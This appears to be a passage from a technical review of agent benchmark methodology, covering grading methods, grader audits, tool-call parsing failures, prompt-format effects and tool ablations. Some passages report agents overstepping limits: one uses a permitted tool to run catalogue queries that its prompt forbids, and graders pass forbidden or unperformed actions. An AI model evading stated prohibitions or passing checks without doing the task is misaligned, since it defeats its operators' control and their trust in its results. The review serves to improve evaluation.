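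The few tests with language models do not establish which of the four changes hurts capable models most. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, completed none of 256 tasks and only 21 of 2,048 operations, so its results could not show whether any of the changes affected its success rate. GPT-6 Luna, reached through Copilot, completed 8 of 16 tasks. Its success rate was 25 percentage points lower at the greater depth and 50 points higher when the feedback repeated the values, but it was also 50 points higher with more slots to choose from, which is unlikely to be a real benefit. The researchers treat these differences as descriptive only, because the 16 episodes used just two random seeds and the design cannot fully separate the effects of single changes from those of combinations.

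### Measuring difficulty afterwards

Measured difficulty doesn't require a theory of what makes a task hard. One common measure is the time a skilled person needs. Another is how often models pass, but a raw pass rate depends on which models took the test. *BRIDGE* (2026) corrects for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its two-parameter form, the probability that model j passes task i is

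P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

where θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the task's difficulty and aᵢ sets how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting this to a table of passes and failures estimates all three, so a failure by a strong model counts as better evidence of difficulty than a failure by a weak one.

In *BRIDGE*, the fitted difficulty tracked the logarithm of human completion time with an R² of 0.81, while estimates of human time based on raw pass rates were much too short. The relationship may not hold for other collections of tasks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tried the same kind of calibration on 1,676 tasks and found a rank correlation of only about 0.42.

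The time a task takes people can understate its difficulty for agents, because agents may struggle with things people do without effort. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, 76.3% of the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for agents. But only 11.1% of the tasks that are easy for people are easy for agents, and 44.4% are hard. The paper attributes this to the demands of reading a screen and interacting with it.

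Pass rates are a flawed measure of difficulty because they depend on the tested models as much as on the tasks. In Microsoft's ThinkingBox results, GPT-5.2 had a higher pass rate on retail tasks (70.2%) than on travel tasks (53.7%), while Qwen3.6-27B had a slightly lower one on retail (43.1%) than on travel (46.4%). A faulty grader can also make a task look hard, because capable models will all fail if the stored answer is wrong.

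A task's designed difficulty doesn't account for what a model already knows. The file service Box introduced functions for organising content into "hubs" in July 2025, after most of the models that Pysklo and colleagues tested had been trained. Without documentation, the models averaged 54.1 points on hub tasks and 73.1 on other Box tasks. Documentation raised the hub average by 19.0 points and the other average by only 3.4. Designers need some pass rates as well as a count of the necessary calls, because the count wouldn't reveal this difference and pass rates alone don't show whether a task is long, unfamiliar or broken.

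### Grading the records left behind

Final-state grading compares the environment's state after an episode with the expected state. For the quiet-room task in ThinkingBox, Microsoft computes a hash (a checksum) of the database and compares it with the hash of the expected database. The agent can look up the ticket first, repeat a failed read or skip an unnecessary one, and still pass. Any difference in the final database makes the agent fail, but the hash doesn't show what the difference is.

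Pysklo and colleagues instead list every record that the agent added, deleted or changed. Each task comes with assertions about this list, such as "one deleted file with this name", and a list of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. The pass rule is

pass = clean × sat₁ × sat₂ × … × satₘ

where each sat is 1 if that assertion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The factor "clean" is 1 only if the assertions and ignored fields account for every change. It also multiplies the benchmark's partial-credit score. An agent that satisfies eight of ten assertions but deletes an unrelated file gets zero for the task instead of eight.

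To grade the invoice task this way, the designer has to let the agent change data. Suppose invoice 1047 starts as "open" and the agent must set it to "escalated" or "on hold" with a new tool, `set_status`. The agent also has a tool for closing disputes. The final-state grader requires the status "on hold" and no other change. A second grader checks for `read_invoice`, `read_payments`, `read_disputes` and `set_status` with the right arguments, in that order, and allows extra calls.

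| What the agent does | Reference sequence | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the invoice and the disputes, then sets "on hold" | Fail | Pass |
| Makes the four reference calls, then closes the dispute | Pass | Fail |
| Sets "on hold" without reading anything | Fail | Pass |

In the first episode, the agent takes the shortest route, and the sequence grader wrongly fails it. In the second, the agent erases a customer's complaint, which the sequence grader does not detect. In the third, final-state grading passes the agent even though it only guessed the right status. One remedy is to add a copy of the task without the dispute and count the pair as solved only if both statuses are right. An agent that always chooses "on hold" then fails.

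Another remedy is to check some events along the way. Lu and colleagues do this in ToolSandbox with milestones, events that must happen, and minefields, events that must not. For the text message, one milestone is the change of the cellular setting, another is a correct search of the contacts, and both must come before the call that sends the message. The last milestone is the message itself in the database. The grader finds the best match between the milestones and the steps of the episode that respects this order, rates each match from 0 to 1 and takes the average, score₊. The final score is

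score = score₊ × 1[score₋ = 0]

where score₋ is the corresponding score for minefields. The second factor is 1 if the agent hit no minefield and 0 otherwise, so a single forbidden event wipes out the whole score.

For the invoice, a milestone requiring `read_disputes` before `set_status` would fail an agent that guessed correctly, while still allowing the shortest route. But each milestone that names a tool call makes the test somewhat rigid again, as a fixed sequence would, and someone has to decide which calls are necessary. One expert wrote ToolSandbox's 1,032 test cases and another checked them by acting as the agent. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this work is hard to scale.

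An agent can also score well on tasks with minefields by doing very little. In some ToolSandbox tasks, a necessary tool is missing and the agent should recognise that it can't finish. Mistral-7B, one of the weakest models in the 2024 tests, often failed to call any tools. It scored 76.8 on these tasks, the highest of all 13 models, but only 9.5 on tasks that needed several tools.

Some requirements can't be checked by looking at a database. The hotel agent has to tell the guest that a quiet room is subject to availability, which it can phrase in many ways. Microsoft uses a language model to answer the yes-or-no question of whether the agent said this, and checks everything else against the database. Other benchmarks use a model to judge the whole episode. This saves the work of writing a check for each task, but the model may give an agent credit for something it only claimed to do, and its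 verdict can vary from run to run.

### What audits of graders have found

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read complete records of 496 episodes from four benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | Method of grading | Episodes | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | Database hash and checks on the agent's messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
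| MCP-Atlas (tools on many servers) | Language-model judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Form of the calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Language-model judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Neither kind of grader is clearly better in this sample. Each benchmark ran with only one model, so the rates could differ for other models.

In one τ²-Bench episode, the user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made the right changes and correctly answered $708. The grader failed the agent because its reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the flights the user was cancelling. In another episode, the user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human. The expected database matched the starting one, so the agent passed without making either return.

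Wrong failures and wrong passes partly cancel out in an average. The τ²-Bench sample had eight wrong failures and three wrong passes, so the score was only 4.5 points too low even though 9.8% of the verdicts were wrong. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because the errors may fall mostly on one model. Vaghasiya and colleagues also built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which checks the records first and uses a language model only to judge qualities such as wording. On 70 tasks and six models, its verdicts matched the experts' in 95.5% of cases. All 19 errors were wrong failures, with none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six for GPT-4o-mini. As a result, the grader found that Sonnet solved 66 tasks and GPT-4o-mini 58, a gap of eight, while the experts counted 66 and 64, a gap of two.

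When a language model judges the results, the grading standard can change between runs. By default, LiveMCPBench's software has a language model write new criteria for each task in every run and then apply them. Over 23 complete runs of one configuration, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent also produced new episodes in each run, so the judge accounts for only part of this spread. Grading the same stored episodes repeatedly would show how much the scores vary because of the judge.

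Final-state grading relies on the tools to record what happened, and better assertions can't fix a tool that doesn't. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 34 tools from four benchmarks with their descriptions and confirmed seven defects. The clearest is in MedAgentBench, a benchmark with simulated patient records. When an agent submits a change to a record, the software replies that it has executed the request, but writes nothing. The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grader treats the reply as evidence that the record changed, so the score only measures whether the agent sent the right request.

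In the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, a tool that adds mobile data is supposed to reject suspended lines, but a programmer had disabled that check. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 episodes in which the agent suspends a line, adds data and reactivates the line. The grader passed all of them before the researchers repaired the tool and none afterwards. None of the reference solutions they replayed triggers the defect, so the experiment shows that the grader can reward a forbidden action, but not how often agents benefit. Comparing whole databases can also miss defects. The airline tool for cancelling a reservation fails to release the seats, but the benchmark creates the expected database with the same tool, so both databases contain the same error.

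An audit has to include passes as well as failures to find problems like these. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 episodes that five benchmarks scored as failures, so its sample can reveal agents that should have passed but not agents that should have failed.

Designers can do much of this checking before they test any model. For the invoice task, a designer could write three short scripts: one that does nothing, one that takes the shortest route, and one that sets the right status and then closes the dispute. Only the second should pass. A separate program should then read the invoice's status directly from the database, in case `set_status` reports a change it never made.

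## Holding the prompt and tool-call format fixed

A grader can only judge actions that took place. In the invoice example, the agent requests `read_disputes` in text, which the harness must recognise as a tool call before it can run the tool. If the harness doesn't, the lookup never happens, and the log looks the same as for an agent that never made the request. A fair comparison needs a fixed prompt and tool-call format, but they also have to suit every model being compared, and these requirements can conflict.

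### From text to action

Before each model call, a short program called a chat template turns the conversation into one string. It marks where each turn begins, inserts the tool descriptions and usually adds instructions for writing a tool call. The model continues the string, and a parser then searches the reply for a call in the expected form, such as a JSON object (named fields in braces) between a pair of tags. For the invoice agent, the object would name the tool `read_disputes` and give the argument C-22.

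A model trained to write tool calls in one format may keep using it when the template specifies another. A parser written for the template's format then finds no calls. The serving software, which runs the model and returns its replies, reports a successful request with an empty list of tool calls, just as it does when a model answers in prose. If the harness stops at the first reply with no parsed call, the episode ends and the agent fails.

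Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, give this failure a definition. Y is the text the model writes, C(Y) is 1 if that text contains an intended call, and P(Y) is the action that the parser returns. A call is masked when

C(Y) = 1 but P(Y) = ∅

Benchmarks normally record the parser's output P(Y), or its consequences, but not the model's raw reply Y, so the results don't show when a call has been masked. This can happen even when the parser has no bug. Wang and Sang replayed 4,254 first replies and found none that the parser should have accepted but didn't; the problem was that the parser had been paired with the wrong model.

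### The same model at 0.00 and 0.96

Wang and Sang's main example is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming, which they ran on the open-source serving program vLLM. vLLM's documentation recommends a parser called Hermes for the Qwen2.5 family, but the Coder models write their tool calls in a different format, a mismatch that a user had already reported. With the recommended setup, the model scored 0.00 on both 100 single-call tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, BFCL, and 100 multi-turn tasks. With an adapter made for the Coder models, which replaces both the template and the parser, it scored 0.96 and 0.19, respectively. The weights, tasks, random seeds and scorer stayed the same.

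Wang and Sang tested all four combinations of the adapter's old and new templates and parsers to see which part mattered. The server recognised 196 of 200 calls with both new parts and 0 of 200 with each of the other combinations. Someone changing one part at a time would have seen no improvement from the right parser and put the old one back.

Under the recommended set-up, the text of 166 of the 200 replies contained a readable JSON call to one of the offered tools. Without rerunning the model, Wang and Sang ran a simple extraction program over the stored replies to the 100 single-call tasks. It recovered 97 calls, 92 of which passed BFCL's official check.

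The error can also distort comparisons between models. On 100 programming problems with a tool for running tests, the server reported no calls from any of five Qwen2.5-Coder models. A text classifier found unparsed calls in 0, 4, 21, 36 and 80 replies, from the smallest model to the largest. The server's counts therefore hid a steep rise in attempts to use the tool as model size increased. The classifier's counts are approximate, since human reviewers agreed with only 36 of 40 sampled detections. With Qwen3 models, whose calls are in the format Hermes parses, the classifier found at most two unparsed calls per 100 replies.

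Repairing the connection can let an agent execute many more tool calls without solving many more tasks. Wang and Sang also ran the 7B model on 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer and changes a database. The new adapter raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636, with at least one call in 103 tasks, but the number of solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10. The three tasks whose outcome changed all went from failed to solved, but three changes in the same direction would occur by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. The 7 tasks solved without any executed calls must have required no change to the database, so a score above zero doesn't prove that the tools work.

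Two further tests were also inconclusive. The repair raised the number of problems solved from 53 to 62 on the 100 programming problems and from 160 to 178 on a random set of 300, but the second increase is not statistically significant after correcting for the study's 27 comparisons. When Wang and Sang trained two copies of the model with different parsers, one executed 10 calls during training and the other 16,844, yet they solved 430 and 427 of 542 held-out problems. The repair had such a large effect on BFCL's single-call tasks because they grade the call itself, whereas τ-bench grades what the calls achieve, and this model achieved little with them.

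### Parsers that read too much

A more lenient parser recovers some masked calls, but it can also record calls the model never made. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), the researchers limited Qwen 3 4B to 200 tokens per reply, and 352 of 500 replies were cut off mid-reasoning. The parser recorded the first tool name in the unfinished reasoning as the model's choice. For the invoice agent, "I don't need `read_payments` yet" would have counted as a call to that tool. The researchers changed the rule to count unfinished reasoning as no call.

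Storing raw replies lets a researcher apply a strict rule and a lenient one to the same text. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a benchmark for very small models, does this with JSON. Its strict rule requires the entire reply to be valid JSON, while its lenient rule takes everything from the first opening brace to the last closing one. Since the replies are identical, the difference between the two rates of valid JSON is due to the parser. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) also uses the raw text to separate empty replies, replies without a call and wrong calls. It classifies a reply as having no call only if none of its parser's variants can find one.

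Following a format and choosing the right tool are different skills, and *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) scores them separately. The model watt-tool-8B followed the required format in only 5.5% of cases, but its F1 score for choosing tools was 88.3%, almost as high as GPT-4o's. (F1 penalises both wrong choices and omissions.) glm-4-9b-chat followed the format in 97.6% of cases but scored 42.1% on choosing tools. A benchmark with a strict parser would probably rank glm-4-9b-chat higher.

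### Experiments that change only the format

Format can matter even when the parser matches it. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of writing an agent's whole record of thoughts, actions and results. These included XML, which encloses each item in named tags, Markdown, which uses light formatting such as headings, and a mix that uses Markdown for the reasoning and XML tags for the actions and results. They ran two models three times on each of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks, using the same harness for every run.

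| Format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Markdown | 21.7% | 30.7% |
| XML | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Markdown and XML | 33.0% | 42.0% |

Changing the format moves each model's score by more than 27 points, but MiMo leads by 9 to 11 points in all four formats. Comparing models tested in different formats can reverse the ranking, since Qwen in the best format beats MiMo in plain Markdown. These were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or call tools. Models with that further training may be less sensitive to the format, or sensitive in a different way.

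*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports that the gap between models depends on the format. Fan gave models 100 hard mathematics problems with three kinds of prompt. The first was a short request to think step by step. The second asked for the answer in a detailed JSON structure, with fields for the known values, the approach and each step. The third asked for the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of JSON from the effect of longer instructions.

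| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost 8.0 points with the longer instructions and another 28.2 with JSON, for a total of 36.2. No answers were lost to parsing errors. Much of Haiku's loss was due to length, since 49% of its JSON replies reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never reached the original limit, and the higher one barely helped it. Fan proposes that keeping track of brackets and fields competes with reasoning when a model is near the limit of its ability. In support of this, both models recovered most of their losses when they reasoned freely before converting the result to JSON.

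In one condition that closely resembles an agent's situation, Fan required GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a function call. Its score fell to 10%, compared with 60% for free text, because it wrote only the call and left out the reasoning. A harness that requires a call in every reply may have the same effect on an agent. However, the study is limited to mathematics and question answering, with no tool results to read. In a later rerun of the detailed JSON prompt, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of about 93%. Fan attributes this to a change in the company's serving system, but Sonnet's other scores held steady, so the rerun weakens the claim that JSON does not lower Sonnet's scores.

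*Notation Matters* tests replacing JSON in the tool loop with two more compact notations: TOON, which relies on indentation and tables, and TRON, which defines a repeated structure once and reuses it. One experiment changes the notation only for the tool descriptions and results that the model reads. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy on one part of BFCL fell from 89% to 53% with TOON. On another benchmark, MCPToolBenchPP, the same model gained 13 points with TOON and 17 with TRON, so the effect of the notation depends on the tasks as well as the model.

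In a second experiment, the model also had to write its calls in the new notation. Accuracy on tasks that need several calls in one reply fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and notation. The compact formats could also use more tokens than JSON, because the agent took another step, with its own reasoning and results, when the parser rejected a call. Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on used 8% more tokens with TOON than with JSON. All of these tests put the tool descriptions in the prompt as text, because companies' function-calling interfaces accept calls only as JSON and so can't be used for this kind of experiment.

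The wording of tool descriptions is another variable. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* generates each description from a single list of fields, types and limits, so every version contains the same information. One version is prose, another is a JSON Schema (a formal description that a program can check), and a third adds detailed error messages to the schema, naming the field that was wrong. The paper tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on eight software tasks with limits of 3, 5, 8 and 12 steps.

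With the schema, the average number of invalid calls fell from 5.39 to 3.72, while that of valid but unhelpful calls rose from 0.93 to 3.03. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model chose worse actions, because a pointless call is counted as unhelpful only if it is well formed. The detailed error messages made no difference to either average. The model solved no tasks with any version, so the experiment can't show whether a better description helps an agent succeed. A model that can sometimes solve the tasks would provide a more useful test.

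### Published scores under a shared harness

Benchmarks usually come with their own prompts and action formats. Zhu and colleagues replaced these when they moved seven benchmarks into UniACE, but kept the tasks and success criteria. Scores changed substantially, with some rising and others falling.

| Benchmark | Model | Published score | Score in UniACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench Database | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
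| AgentBench Database | Llama-2-70B | 13.0% | 55.5% |
| τ-bench Retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench Retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ²-bench Retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| τ²-bench Telecom | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9% | 69.3% |

In AgentBench Database, agents answer questions by querying a database. The original harness had them write actions as plain text, while UniACE uses structured tool calls. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.6 points higher with UniACE. Judging by the logs, this was mainly because fewer of its actions failed to parse. Its lead over Llama-2-70B shrank from 23.7 points to 7.8.

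On τ-bench Retail, GPT-4o led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 41.2 points in the published results but trailed it by 27.0 in UniACE. After reading episodes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote short calls that the harness could run immediately, while GPT-4o's longer replies delayed the calls or didn't fit the format. If so, the shared harness introduced a new formatting problem, and the UniACE score understates GPT-4o's ability.

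These comparisons are much less controlled than the format experiments. The first column of scores comes from the benchmarks' own reports, and the second from a harness with different prompts, memory handling and stopping rules. The 26.6-point difference therefore does not isolate the effect of the action format. Measuring that effect would require running UniACE with only the old text format restored.

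An agent can also look safe because its calls fail to parse. Agent-SafetyBench scores the share of episodes without unsafe behaviour. In UniACE, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 31.2% to 21.0%, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 37.3% to 22.9%. After reading the episodes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the new interface carried out more of the agents' actions, including harmful ones that might previously have failed to parse.

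### One prompt for all models, or one for each

In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework*, Zhu and colleagues want the common harness to cover the prompt structure, memory format, tool interface and parser, because these vary widely. BFCL's prompt, for instance, has about 200 words and mainly specifies the output format, while Hugging Face's open-source harness smolagents adds about 2,000 words with worked examples and a planning procedure. Instructions that belong to the task, such as the role of a customer-service agent, can still differ between benchmarks.

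Fan's results show how much a shared format can favour some models. When both models get the detailed JSON prompt, Sonnet is 36.2 points ahead of Haiku. When both get the short prompt, the gap is 0.6 points. The same concern applies to UniACE, whose logs attribute 37.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures and 16.9% of Gemini-3-Flash's to parsing problems, even though both models use the shared interface.

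Researchers may not be able to send every model the same tool description. OpenAI's interface restricts the characters and length of function names, and it rejects a type of open-ended field that Google's Gemini accepts. Gemini rejects `additionalProperties`, the schema keyword used to forbid extra fields. Researchers can limit their tools to what every company accepts or write a version for each company, but either choice can affect the scores.

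The alternative is to tune the prompt for each model. A developer who puts a model into a product will do this anyway, so the result shows what the model can do with suitable instructions. For models A and B, where s(A, f) is A's score with format f, the two comparisons are

shared format: s(A, f) − s(B, f)

tuned formats: max s(A, f) − max s(B, f)

with each maximum taken over the formats that the researcher tried for that model. This makes the effort spent on tuning a new variable. A laboratory that tries 50 prompts for its own model and one for a competitor's has not made a fair comparison. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be partly luck, so the researcher should choose prompts on one set of tasks and report results on another.

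It is also hard to predict which change will help. In one of Wang and Sang's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was supposed to test its code with the tool `run_tests`. On 23 of 100 problems, it instead tried to call the function it had been asked to write. With a fuller description of the tool, it made 22 such errors. An instruction to reason before calling the tool raised the number to 59, although reasoning first had helped in Fan's tests. With the official template, the model made 22 errors again. Adding a strict setting, which prevents the model from generating a call that doesn't fit the schema, removed all of these errors and raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 61. A researcher who gave up after the first three changes would have blamed the model. The strict schema contains `additionalProperties`, so it could not have been used unchanged with Gemini.

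Zhu and colleagues answer several other objections to a shared harness. They argue that it would not slow innovation, because companies can keep improving their products while researchers separately compare models under fixed conditions. They reject commercial harnesses such as Claude Code as a common standard because running a competitor's model there measures how well it works with software designed for another model. That is a good argument, but it applies to some extent to any harness. They add that the tool standard MCP covers only how tools connect, not prompts, memory or what happens when a call doesn't parse. To keep the common harness from becoming outdated, they propose numbered versions, with no direct comparison of scores between versions.

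A test under fixed conditions has been compared to a written exam, because a candidate who fails is unlikely to do well in practice. Masked calls are an exception. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.00 on tasks where 92 of its 100 replies contained a correct call, and a developer who installed the right adapter would have found the model usable.

### Several formats and a check before scoring

One compromise is to run every model in the same few formats and report each result. If the ranking holds in all of them, as it did in Qin and colleagues' comparison, the choice of format matters less for that comparison. If the gap between models changes as much as it did between Sonnet and Haiku, a single number would be misleading. Some developers already train on several formats. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training a family of open models on all nine combinations of three notations for tool descriptions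 and three for tool calls. In one evaluation across six combinations, the model sometimes wrote `date_of_birth` where a tool required `dob`. Fixing what the report calls a "simple bug" raised BFCL accuracy from 74.65% to 76.98%. Testing every model in a single shared format would not have exposed such an error unless someone read the logs.

A second compromise allows each model its own template and parser but requires proof that they work. Wang and Sang provide a 98-line program that sends a simple request with a tool attached and checks that the server returns a call with the right name and readable arguments. It then repeats the request with a setting that requires a call. For the invoice agent, the request could be to read invoice 1047. An empty list of calls would stop the evaluation before it produced a score. The check can miss problems because a model may write a simple call correctly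 and a complicated one badly. Wang and Sang therefore also recommend reporting how many calls the model wrote, how many the parser accepted and how many the environment executed.

Templates need checking too. The one Wang and Sang adopted for Qwen2.5-Coder included worked examples with a weather tool that their tasks didn't offer. They rewrote the examples to use `run_tests`, because the originals could have prompted the model to call the weather tool.

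In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a shared harness to give 15 open models the same 24 tasks, tools and limits, but treated each model's chat template as part of the configuration. Each model first completed an unscored practice episode. These episodes showed that the planned output limit was cutting off successful work, so the researchers raised it before fixing the rules. In the scored runs, the software recorded separately whether an episode ended with a text reply and no call, a call that the server couldn't parse, or a reply cut off before any action. All three endings counted towards the score, and no model got a reminder to use its tools. Three of the 15 configurations completed none of the 24 tasks in their standard form, which calls for checking the recorded endings before blaming the models.

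## Varying which tools the model can use

Once the harness recognises a model's calls, a researcher can test whether the tools help. The usual method is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component and measures the effect on the score. In the invoice example, the researcher would run the agent with and without `read_disputes`. The result depends on how the researcher removes the tool and on what, if anything, replaces it.

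### Three ways to take a tool away

An agent's tool access is the set of tools it can call. Its tool menu is the set of tool descriptions the harness shows the model. Three common treatments change access and menu in different ways.

| Treatment | Does the model see the description? | Does a call work? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool from the environment | Yes | No |
| Hide the description | No | Yes, if the model guesses the name |
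| Forbid the tool in the prompt | Yes | Yes, if the model disobeys |

If the researcher removes the tool but leaves its description, the invoice agent requests `read_disputes`, gets an error and knows it is missing something. It may then answer "hold" out of caution. If the researcher hides only the description, the agent sees a rule about disputes but no way to look them up, although the names of the other two tools make the missing one easy to guess. If the researcher bans the tool in the prompt, the agent knows it could read the disputes and may do so anyway. The three treatments can therefore give three different scores. The researcher has to remove both the tool and its description to get an agent that neither has the tool nor expects it.

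Bans in the prompt can fail, as Liu and Han found before they enforced their ban on web access at the network level. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) give another example in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, which studies an agent that answers business questions by querying a database. The prompt forbids the agent to query the database's catalogue, a built-in list of tables and columns, but the tool that runs the agent's final query also accepts catalogue queries. On one task, the agent used that tool to list the tables, which ended the episode with the list as its answer.

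Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, enforce tool access in software. They ran 27 models on TAE-Bench, a set of 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. Every model uses the same version of the OpenCode harness with OpenCode's own tools disabled, so an agent can open a file or do a calculation only through 27 shared tools. Two of these tools reach the web, and the harness offers them only on tasks that need web access. In replay mode, the web tools return stored responses, and a request with no stored response produces an error instead of going online.

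Even with this much control, the value of a single tool would be hard to measure because the tools overlap. The 27 tools include a command line and a Python interpreter with libraries for mathematics and spreadsheets. If a researcher removed the calculator, the agent could do the arithmetic in Python, so the ablation would measure only how convenient the calculator is. To measure the value of calculation, the researcher would have to remove Python and the command line too, which would also remove many of the agent's other abilities.

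Models with the same tools can use them very differently. Liu and colleagues compare four models on one task, an audit of 32 receipts, which all four completed. GPT-6.1 Sol combined the receipts into four large images and needed 14 calls, while GPT-6.1 Terra ran text recognition on each receipt separately and needed 50. Models from the same company tend to choose more similar mixes of tools than models from different companies. The average distance between mixes was 0.379 within a company and 0.446 across companies, where 0 means identical mixes.

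A shared interface can suit some models better than others, so Liu and colleagues overstate their case when they write that TAE-Bench's design ensures the harness introduces no differences in capability. The benchmark covers recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it gives every model the same tools, so its results cannot show how much any model's performance would drop without a particular tool.

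### From plain reasoning to working tools

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tried to separate the benefit of a tool from the drawbacks of using it by adding one component at a time. Their main tests use GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems. Most versions of the problems contain added distractors, such as a sentence about a different person selling hair clips to different customers. The only tool is a calculator.

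In the first condition, the model reasons in plain text. In the second, it gets a prompt in the style used for tool calling, but no tools. In the third, it gets a no-op tool, which it can call normally but which returns nothing useful. In the fourth, it gets a working calculator.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-style prompt, no tools | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
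| No-op calculator | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

The total effect is the sum of the three differences between neighbouring rows:

Acc(working) − Acc(plain) = Δ(style) + Δ(protocol) + Δ(execution)

For Qwen3-4B, using the unrounded scores, these are

Δ(style) = 84.84 − 85.44 = −0.60

Δ(protocol) = 30.64 − 84.84 = −54.20

Δ(execution) = 52.08 − 30.64 = +21.44

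and they add up to −33.36 points. Compared with the no-op calculator, the working one raises accuracy by 21 points. Compared with having no tools, it lowers accuracy by 33. The other two models show the same reversal, with +24.8 against −15.6 points for Qwen3-32B and +27.8 against −14.1 for GPT-4.1-mini. Someone deciding whether to give a model a calculator needs the comparison with plain reasoning. The comparison with the no-op tool shows only that a model set up to rely on a calculator does better when the calculator works.

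Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the tool-calling procedure a "tool-use tax", but much of it may be specific to their set-up. Their prompt for the tool-using agent requires it to call the calculator for all arithmetic and forbids it to calculate "in your head". An agent that obeys has no permitted way to solve the problem when the calculator returns nothing useful. Some of the 54-point loss may therefore come from the agent obeying the prompt. The plain-reasoning prompt also instructs the model to work step by step before answering, while the tool prompt instructs it to explain briefly afterwards. A fairer no-op condition would let the model do the arithmetic itself when the tool fails.

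The formula makes the three differences add up to the total whatever the conditions contain, so this isn't evidence that the differences have separate causes.

The researchers also tested an oracle tool, which returns the correct final answer whatever calculation the model submits. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 52.1% to 89.2%. A perfect calculator would help less, because it would return a wrong answer if the model submitted the wrong calculation. GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2% with the oracle, 8.5 points below its score with no tools. This may be because an agent working in stages submits an intermediate calculation, receives the final answer instead and continues calculating with it.

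A second oracle removed the distractors and barely changed Qwen3-4B's score (52.5%). The distractors, which the paper presents as the reason to doubt tools, seem to matter little here. On the original problems without distractors, the same model scored 91.0% with plain reasoning and 51.2% with the calculator. For all three models, the gap between plain reasoning and the calculator was wider on the original problems than on average.

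A change to the harness recovered much of the loss. The researchers trained a small classifier to decide, whenever the agent was about to answer, whether to send it back for another tool call. The classifier and an instruction to reason in words first together raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 74.9% on questions held back from training, though the extra steps add computation.

All three models date from 2025 and could already solve most of these problems without a calculator. On HotpotQA, where the tools search and read supporting text, scores with working tools were only 0.6 to 2.5 points lower than with plain reasoning. The 33-point loss comes from a small model, easy arithmetic and a strict prompt. Newer models with more tool training may lose much less, or nothing.

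### What a tool does and what it shows

Unlike a calculator, which only returns results, many tools also show the agent part of its environment, so removing one takes away information as well as a function. For example, the database agent that Khoeurn and colleagues studied sees a vocabulary of business terms, but not the names of the tables and columns that hold the data. Its translator tool turns a structured request in these terms into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The agent can read the real names in that SQL, and it usually then writes the final query itself. Without the translator, it has to guess the names.

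To separate the two losses, the researchers replaced the translator with a lookup tool. For each business term, it returns the matching table and column, and it writes no SQL. This is an information-matched substitute, meaning that it shows the agent what the original tool showed but does none of its work. If s is the success rate, then

s(translator) − s(neither) = [s(translator) − s(lookup)] + [s(lookup) − s(neither)]

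For Gemini 3.1 Pro on 197 tasks that use Google's BigQuery database, this gives

64.8 − 58.2 = (64.8 − 83.1) + (83.1 − 58.2)

6.6 = −18.3 + 24.9

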